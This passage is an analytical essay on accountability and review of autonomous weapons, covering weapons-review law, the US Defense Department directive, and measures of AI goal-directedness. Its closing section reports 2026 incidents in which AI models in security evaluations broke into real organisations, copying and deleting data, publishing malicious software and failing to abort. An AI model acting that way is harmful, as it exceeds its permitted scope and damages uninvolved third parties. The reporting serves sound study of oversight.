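The reviewing officials approved the munition after tests that included launchers and tanks but no ordinary trucks. That was poor work, but it would be hard to prosecute as a war crime, because a prosecutor would normally have to connect their approval to a crime someone else committed, and there may be no such crime. Unless they lied about the tests, they would more likely face discipline than prison.

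The case against the **designer** depends on what she found and whom she told. Suppose her tests showed that the software mistook one in eight box-shaped trucks for a launcher. If she reported this and the army bought the munition anyway, much of the responsibility passes to the army. If she hid it, she may have committed fraud, and the victims' families would have a strong argument that her company was negligent. Rethinking SLIC points out that civil claims do not necessarily require intent and can be brought against companies as well as people.

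Such a claim can be hard to win. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, holding that the law protected the government and its contractors from suits over combat operations. So even a designer who hid her test results might never have to answer for it in an American court.

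The **state** can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. Digital Watch quotes the expert group's 2022 report as affirming that "every internationally wrongful act of a State" entails its responsibility, including acts involving these weapons. Soldiers launched the munition as part of their duties, so the strike is the state's act even though none of them intended it. The claimant has to show that the state broke a rule, but does not have to prove a crime.

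On the usual view, an attacker who takes all feasible precautions and makes a reasonable mistake has not broken the rules on targeting. So if the army tested the software well and searched the road properly, it may owe the families nothing. If the reviewers ignored ordinary trucks or the commander ignored the hospital's message, the families' claim is much stronger. That claim can combine failures by several people, even if none of them could be convicted for their own part.

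States also rarely let foreign victims sue them over military operations, so the families would usually need their own government to bring the claim. Iran took the airliner case to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

Crootof proposes "war torts" to make such payments less exceptional. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring somebody, usually remedied by compensation. Under her proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of IHL involving autonomous weapons even when nobody had the intent needed for a crime. She compares this to the growth of accident law during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured many people without anyone intending it.

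The proposal is sensible because it separates compensation from guilt, and a state that had to pay for each ambulance it hit would have a reason to test its weapons for that mistake. Its main difficulty is again the reasonable mistake. Families are certain to be compensated only if hitting a protected vehicle counts as a violation however careful the attackers were, and governments would resist that rule because families could then demand the same for ordinary bombs. Nor would money satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

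### The nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company that made it.

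A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who relied on one bored person to catch the software's errors.

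Elish's worry is compatible with the responsibility gap, because an institution under pressure may blame somebody for a death even when nobody deserves blame. After the strike on the ambulance, the launch record would contain the operator's name, while the decision to leave trucks out of the tests might appear only in the minutes of a meeting four years earlier. If the operator had been supervising the munition by video and had five seconds to stop it, investigators could also say that he had failed to intervene, although people in his position tend to trust the machine. Adding a person to the system can therefore make it easier to find somebody to punish without making the ambulance any safer.

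### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The idea had been in the group's principles since 2019 and had wide support. One delegation specifically praised it at the United Nations session in September 2026. The United States takes the same view. According to the Lieber Institute, the US position leaves accountability with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. In den Bosch's summary of the final report includes responsibility and accountability, so the report very likely kept the statement in some form.

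Under this rule, an officer cannot defend herself by saying that the munition chose to hit an ambulance, and a government cannot treat the strike as the act of a third party. The draft also required states to ensure individual accountability.

The statement does not settle whether a court can convict anyone, because it creates no new crime and does not lower the standard in Article 30. The draft held people responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", so the commander is responsible for launching the munition into that area on that day. If that decision was reasonable, she can be fully responsible for it and still be innocent. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is mostly right about individuals, since a person without control either escapes blame or is blamed unfairly, but a state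 can owe compensation regardless of what its operators could control.

Holding someone responsible also depends on whether investigators can find out what happened. The December draft required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on 3 September that he had amended paragraphs 45 and 46, probably the ones on suppressing and investigating violations, to reflect differing national obligations. He said he had also cut paragraph 46 to its essence so that it did not interfere in internal matters. The group then also removed the references to traceability and explainability, which would have helped investigators reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did.

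Armies can keep the evidence without waiting for a treaty. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a 2026 intergovernmental conference on military AI recommended that armed forces document their decisions when they use automated weapons, so that others can establish who is accountable. In the ambulance case, investigators would need the seeker's last images, the confidence of the match, the threshold and who set it, the test results, and the messages that reached the commander before launch. If the explosion destroyed the only copy of the images, they might never learn whether the munition classified the ambulance as a launcher or hit it while homing in on a launcher parked behind it.

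## Reviews of a weapon before it is built and used

International law requires many states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. The United States adds a further review for some autonomous weapons, in which three senior defence officials must agree before developers start serious work and again before troops receive the weapon. The munition that hit the ambulance had passed its tests because they included no ordinary trucks. If the reviewing officials had required tests with trucks, the army would probably have found the fault before the first mission.

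### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal weapons review.

A reviewer usually starts with the treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. She then considers whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. She judges the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could murder a prisoner with it.

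The treaty leaves nearly everything else to governments. It does not specify who conducts the review or what evidence they need, or require governments to publish the result. No outside body checks the reviews. A country that buys a missile must carry out its own review even if the seller has already done one, partly because the two countries may have joined different treaties.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but by most counts only about twenty states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires states outside the Protocol to review weapons. The ICRC argues that every state has to review its weapons, because a state cannot otherwise know that it is obeying the rules on using them. The United States never joined the Protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since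 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36.

The expert group in Geneva repeated the Article 36 test in its 2019 principles. Under its report that year, states could choose their own method of review, and sharing good practice was voluntary. The September 2026 report probably keeps the duty to review in similar terms, but it cannot extend that duty to states outside the Protocol. A lawyer reviewing a weapon would want the manufacturer to demonstrate "predictability" and "traceability", but she cannot cite the new report to demand them because both words were deleted.

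### Why a weapon that selects targets is harder to review

A lawyer can review a rifle almost entirely apart from its use, by looking at its bullet, range and accuracy. Training and orders deal with whether a soldier fires it at a fighter or a civilian.

A munition that finds rocket launchers does some of the work of distinguishing targets from other objects, so the reviewer has to know how accurately it does this. Its accuracy depends on the software, the training images and the place where the army will use it, since more traffic means more wrong matches. A sensible review would therefore approve it only under certain conditions, such as open country, little traffic and searches of less than an hour. The officer who plans the mission has to be told these conditions for them to have any effect.

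The reviewer also needs engineers, because legal analysis cannot show what a neural network has learned. When the buyer is foreign, the manufacturer may also withhold its training data as a trade secret.

The amount of testing can be very large. Suppose the software wrongly matches a lorry to its target profile with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it makes no mistake in *n* tests is:

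(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A weapon with a 1% error rate has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests without a mistake. So engineers who want to be 95% confident that the error rate is under 1% need 299 tests in a row without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that it is under 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The tests must also resemble the conditions of the war, because engineers who test a weapon on 3,000 images of one parked lorry in a desert learn little about how it will handle lorries in snow.

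Strictly, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define how large an update has to be to make an existing weapon new. Many lawyers would include any update that significantly changes what a weapon does, but engineers may not know whether an update has done that until they test it.

It can be unclear what to review when the weapon is one of the networks that worry Sari. If a drone, a distant radar and a server can all contribute to an attack, a lawyer who reviews only the drone misses part of the system that selects the target.

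### Two approvals in Washington

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a legal review whenever the department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The senior review is an additional requirement that applies to fewer weapons.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first approval and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. A working group supports them, with representatives from their offices, the department's lawyers, its testers and others. It can also advise a military service on whether a weapon needs the review.

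| Subject | Findings before formal development | Findings before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations with the interface, doctrine and training confirm this |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to the limits people intend, or else stop or ask | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
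| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate finding | They have adequate training and can understand the interface |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
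| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The second list has no separate finding on risk to non-targets. The directive partly covers this risk elsewhere by requiring tests to take account of "unintended engagement", a term that includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Still, it would be better if the official who decides whether troops get the weapon reviewed the risk to non-targets again, because test results are available by then.

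The directive requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, which a weapon that never fired would achieve. The directive sets no figure for an acceptable level. The research under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but if none applies to a particular weapon, the three officials decide what is acceptable.

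The first approval is required before formal development, but engineers may already have built and fired prototypes by then. Formal development begins at a stage called Milestone B in a major programme, and after a preliminary design review in other programmes. The second approval is required before fielding, which is defined more strictly and covers any operational use, even of a prototype. A commander therefore needs the second approval even for a strike described as an experiment.

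### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, robotic vehicles or uncrewed vessels
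- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second and third exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning things rather than people. But a crewed aircraft is presumably still materiel, so an exempt weapon could kill the people aboard.

The third exemption is looser than the second. A gun that protects a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the directive does not repeat that condition for a gun that protects an uncrewed vessel. This seems backwards, because the case for letting a machine react in seconds is strongest when sailors would otherwise die, whereas a navy can replace a lost drone boat. The difference is probably there because an uncrewed boat has nobody on board to defend it, but that may also be a reason for more care.

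Exempt weapons still need legal review, testing and ordinary approval. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four officials involved asks. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver would let troops have a weapon before the three officials had judged its test results. But it covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires that review. The duties to test weapons and have lawyers review them are in other sections, so on a plain reading they still apply.

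Under the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the act does not require another notice if the department extends the waiver. They suggest adding one, which would take the department very little work.

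### A ship's gun, a radar hunter and an updated drone

A gun that defends a crewed warship against missiles does not need the senior review if a sailor supervises it and can stop it. The exemption depends on how the gun is used as well as on the hardware. The navy would need both approvals to have the same gun select trucks on a beach as targets, because it would no longer be defending the ship against a sudden attack. It would also need both to have the gun select swimmers carrying explosives, because the targets would be people.

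A loitering munition that searches for hostile radars gets no exemption, because it attacks instead of defending, uses explosives, and has no supervisor once out of radio contact. At the first approval, officials would look at how it stays within its time and area limits when the enemy jams satellite navigation, and how the planned missions deal with a radar beside a school. By the second, they should have results from trials against an enemy who switches radars off or sets out cheap transmitters as decoys. They would also want to know what crews are taught about the things the seeker cannot detect.

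The army could avoid all this by locking the munition so that it attacks only radars a crew has already located. It would then count as semi-autonomous and be exempt, even if its software could still search for targets on its own. Just Security notes that the department already fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, although they can act fully autonomously.

The updated drone is the hardest of the three. Suppose the senior officials approved it to find tanks in open desert, and two years later engineers give it a new recognition model. The new model finds 95% of tanks, up from 88%, but mistakes 3% of excavators for tanks, up from 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many excavators there are.

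A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The drone's algorithm has clearly changed, but the new model may still be within that scope if the officials approved "image recognition of tanks in open desert". It probably isn't if they approved one version of the software with a stated error rate. The directive doesn't specify how precisely an approval must describe the weapon, so a programme office has a good reason to ask for a broad approval.

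The other changes are easier to recognise. An update that lets the drone target lorries changes the target set, one that prepares it for use in towns changes the environment, and one that lets it escort convoys changes the mission. Each would probably need two new approvals, the first before the modified version enters formal development.

The enemy can change its countermeasures while the drone stays the same. If the other side starts covering farm machinery with tank-shaped frames, testers can no longer rely on the old results to estimate how often the drone will be wrong. The text on new senior reviews refers to modified versions, so an unmodified drone might not need a new review. It is instead covered by a duty to monitor whether a change in the operational environment requires more testing. Somebody in the field therefore has to report the frames to the testers, and someone has to decide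 whether to keep flying the drone in the meantime.

### Keeping track of operating states

Testers also need a way to tell what an update has changed. The directive uses two ideas from engineering. An **operating state** is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A **state transition matrix** describes how the system can move from one state to another. The invented matrix below is for a simple attack drone, with the current state on the left and the next state along the top.

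| From / to | Locked | Search | Track | Attack | Break off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Break off | Yes | No | No | No | – |

The drone can attack only something it has first tracked, and once it breaks off it has to be locked before it can search again. The designers have permitted eight of the 20 possible transitions between its five states. A system with *k* states has *k*(*k* − 1) possible transitions, so adding a sixth state, such as firing back in self-defence, would raise the total to 30. The designers would have to permit or block each of the ten new transitions, and testers would have to check that the blocks work.

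After the initial operational tests, any change to the system must be tested to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state also gets its own tests, as the department's director of operational testing directs. A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. For example, if an update let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, testing that step alone would not be enough, because the update removes a safeguard that the rest of the design may rely on.

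The new recognition model would not change the matrix. The same eight transitions would be possible, but different objects would trigger them, and the drone would be more likely to move from "search" to "track" and then to "attack" in response to an excavator. The directive covers this by requiring tests to identify "other relevant changes" as well as new states. Those other changes will often matter most for software that has learned from examples.

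The same problem arises if the drone learns while in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the system to be tested again. A drone that altered its own model during a mission would be using an untested version of its software.

The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good safety rule, because a drone that has started hitting excavators needs a quick repair. But the repair also changes the algorithm, and if the change is large enough to need senior approval, troops may have to choose between using a version they know is faulty and doing without the drone.

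### Is the review too weak or too slow?

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise, though it accepts that the directive shows the department is serious about having policies and processes. It notes that the new version revises the 2012 policy without radically changing it and is valid only for a limited period. In its review of the first version ten years earlier, it objected that senior officials could waive the restrictions.

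The directive has other limits. It binds only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to an armed drone that the CIA or a police force operated without the department's involvement. The officials who approve a weapon work for the department that wants it. They do not have to publish their reasons, and a later defense secretary can rewrite the rules.

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Paul Scharre has likewise described it as a process for making decisions about weapons nobody had yet proposed. On this view, the directive is meant to make senior people look at an unusual weapon early, while they can still change the design, so it is a mistake to fault it for not banning weapons.

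Defenders of the process can also point out that armies have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026) that he was not especially worried about a revision of the policy, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That trust is reasonable where a failure would hurt the army itself, since a munition that hits the troops who launched it will not stay in service for long. The incentive is weaker when the software mistakes a foreign farmer's excavator for a tank, because the unit may never find out.

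The opposite complaint is that the review deters useful weapons. A programme manager who needs three busy Pentagon officials to sign off twice may prefer to keep an operator's approval in the design and avoid the review. Misunderstanding the policy can also deter proposals, because an official who believes that the directive bans autonomous weapons will not propose one. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in 2022 that confusion about the policy remained widespread.

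The 2023 revision dealt with some of this. It grew from 15 pages to 24, and Breaking Defense reported that the experts it consulted found the longer text more helpful because it added a flowchart and the working group without imposing major new limits. A programme manager can now find out in advance whether a weapon needs the review, which removes the confusion, but the review still requires six signatures.

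Outsiders cannot easily tell which complaint is more accurate, because the department reveals so little. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". The department was then starting Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected that the programme might force a decision on such weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

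If only a few weapons have ever gone through the process, the review may be deterring the services from proposing them, or the exemptions may cover nearly everything the services want to buy. Congress should be able to find out which, because the department must report annually to the congressional defence committees until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, including any that received a waiver. The public would learn a good deal if the department published just the number of requests, approvals and refusals, and doing so would give an enemy almost no information.

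### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The yearly review is meant to keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities" and ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to the memorandum as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues.

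"Deliberate" is a more cautious word than the Pentagon had been using. In January, Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, his order that month on "any lawful use" of AI models implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

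Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the revision in June. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on these weapons, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. Vincent (2026) reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that Gallego also raised the risks of target recommendations from decision-support software.

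The directive does not currently require anyone to review target files or the software that compiles them. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in a target file.

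A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text contains no such rule, so the official probably used "in the loop" to mean that a person is involved somewhere.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report. No revised directive appears to have been published since. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it. If it did revise the directive, Congress should know, because an earlier defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

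Congress has also been drafting its own rules. The House draft of the next defence act would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate draft is much more detailed. It would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but according to Basumallik and colleagues it does not address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a law that expires after a year or two, so that Congress would have to review it.

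A yearly review of the directive would create a similar problem for weapons that already have approval. Several years can pass between a munition's first and second approvals, so its designers might have to satisfy three or four versions of the rules. The present text requires a new review when the weapon changes substantially, but does not cover changes to the standard officials used to approve it.

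## Using these tests to define goal-directed AI

The American directive and paragraph 25 of the Geneva report both define an autonomous weapon by what it can do once people stop choosing for it, and neither mentions a machine's goals. Rules for AI in general tend to refer to goals, because the same model can plan a holiday and break into a server, and no short list of functions covers both. Roughly, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour makes most sense when we assume it chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make this more exact, but their tests classify weapons quite differently from how lawyers do.

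### Three accounts of having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if assuming it does is a good way to predict its behavior. Someone playing chess against a computer may know nothing about its code, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. She doesn't have to decide whether it really wants anything. This is a problem for lawyers because whether a system has goals then seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who can trace every step of the program may be able to predict its moves without mentioning goals.

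*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects, which an experimenter can test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse heads right, though the floor is icy and it sometimes slips the wrong way. Suppose the experimenters make the floor so icy that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, and give it enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left in order to end up on the right. If the mouse makes this switch, the cheese was the reason for its behaviour.

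A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about most programs trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally does not.

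Dennett's idea becomes a number in the work of MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The observer may assume any level of competence, but nothing else about the system. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an 80% chance to the side with the cheese, and a random guess gives 50%. The score is the difference between the average logarithms of the two:

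(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it isn't moving at random either.

### A mine, a missile and a radar hunter

Suppose an army has a pressure mine, a missile that its crew fires at one radar they have located, and a munition like the Harpy that searches for any hostile radar.

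Describing the mine as exploding under weight predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it wants to destroy trucks, since the description also covers a cow that steps on it. Assuming a goal is more useful for the missile and the Harpy. The crew of a lorry-mounted radar can expect the missile to turn after them if they drive off, even if they don't know its guidance equations. Crews also switch off their radars when a Harpy is nearby because they expect it to look for another radar. In Dennett's sense, the missile and the Harpy both have goals.

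None of the three is likely to count as an agent on its own under Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose a mechanic connects the missile's fins the wrong way round, so that a command to turn left turns it right. An ordinary missile would steer itself away from the radar until it crashed. It responds when the target moves, but only by applying the same rule to new information. The munition and the mine have the same limitation. All three pass if they are considered together with their designers. Engineers would have chosen another fuse for the mine, for example, if pressure fuses did not work. A missile that could relearn its controls after damage might pass without its designers, even though a person had chosen its target.

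In simplified versions of the three weapons, the mine has two options, to explode or not. The goal of destroying vehicles without exploding on an empty road predicts its behaviour perfectly, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The missile has four directions to choose from. Its target radar is in one of them and it always goes that way, so it scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The munition has the same four directions, but two of them contain hostile radars. The goal of hitting any hostile radar predicts only that it will take one of those two, so it scores only 0.69.

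| Weapon | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? | Score in the example | Does it select its target under the US directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Hardly | No | 0.69 | Excluded by name |
| Missile fired at a chosen radar | Yes | Not usually | 1.39 | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Not usually | 0.69 | Yes |

The weapon that chooses its own target therefore looks less goal-directed than the one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect with a program that crossed a small grid to reach a goal. When they enlarged the goal area, the program's score for reaching it fell, because easier success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming at anything. The score stayed high when they measured it against a narrower goal, such as the nearest goal squares. Likewise, the munition's score would return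 to 1.39 if the munition always attacked the stronger signal and the observer tested for that.

None of the three theories classifies the weapons as the directive does, because the theories are about whether a machine's behaviour aims at an outcome, while "select and engage" is about a decision that people leave to the machine. A missile can chase a radar very effectively without having selected it as a target. A law that regulated weapons by their goal-directedness score would restrict this missile before it restricted the munition.

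The score would also be hard to use in court because it depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure, and each side's expert could pick the ones that suited it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost any predictable system looks fully goal-directed if the outcomes measured are its own actions. Investigators also cannot calculate the score from records of an accident alone, since they need to try out other ways of behaving in the same environment.

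### Definitions in AI governance

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that works out, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Because the level can vary, a system needs only some autonomy to meet that part of the definition, and a spam filter can qualify as well as a program that runs a warehouse. The Act then treats them differently mainly according to their use and risk, so it doesn't need a theory of how goal-directed a system is. This works for a law about AI as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a rule only for systems that act by themselves.

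In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) try to describe such systems along four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, which they divide into six grades adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the power to change an environment. Goal complexity depends on how many steps, choices and smaller goals a task involves. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. Like the Geneva drafters, they don't require a machine to have beliefs or desires resembling a person's.

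The treatment of efficacy is the most useful part for comparison with weapons. An agent with a moderate amount of power rates 2 out of 5 in a simulation, 3 if it can affect the world only through people, and 4 if it can act on physical objects directly. Programs that act over the internet don't fit this scale well, because one can delete a company's records without going through a person or acting on a physical object. Such a program should probably rate a 4, since nobody may be able to restore the records.

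*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver, such as the officer with the list of 40 rocket launchers, steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer, such as the sailor beside the automatic gun, can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

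*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, classifies Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as based on the agent's performance and Feng and colleagues' scale as based on the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice, so the same model can run at any of the five levels. The Geneva text generally treats the drone with an unused autonomous mode as autonomous, but on their scale it stays at a low level while a pilot flies it. They acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that an agent that needs approval to make money may look safer than one that doesn't, but the risks are similar if the user approves everything with a click.

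Their "user" can also be another AI, so an agent that needs a second program to approve every step counts as no more autonomous than one that needs a person to. The American directive avoids this by defining an operator as a person, and a rule meant to keep humans in control of AI agents would need to do the same.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, lists dangerous traits instead of levels. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Officials can check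 that figure fairly easily, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do.

The bill would also ban "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, quotes the text as covering characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and listing six of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI because of what later AI might do, since the sponsors say today's models can do both.

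This is a good objection to the words "could lead to", which require a forecast, but a weaker one to testing capability. Paragraph 25 also covers machines that have never hurt anyone, but an engineer can check on a test range whether a drone identifies, selects and engages a target. To check whether research has become "greatly" faster, people would first have to agree on a figure. The bill's breadth also has more serious consequences than the directive's, because systems covered by the directive face tests and reviews, whereas violating the bill could mean up to 20 years in prison.

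An advance summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used different wording and included systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance. That wording would help cover a munition whose makers have only locked its autonomous mode, although people would disagree about what counts as "easily".

### When test models entered real systems

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and a longer Anthropic assessment added a fourth in September. These cases are a good trial for the tests from weapons law because the models were carrying out attacks, but on targets that nobody meant them to attack.

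In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Four Claude models got into outsiders' systems in seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no person taking part.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model concluded it was inside a replica of the whole internet and stopped when it realised it wasn't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort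 its task. Mythos 5 also attacked real targets in a separate British government test, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

**Who selected the target?** In the Opus 4.7 case, the testers chose a name and the model selected a company that matched it. The name worked like a target profile, and the model applied it to the wrong object, much as a missile might lock onto a ferry. Unlike the missile's seeker, which cannot tell a ferry from its intended target, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it.

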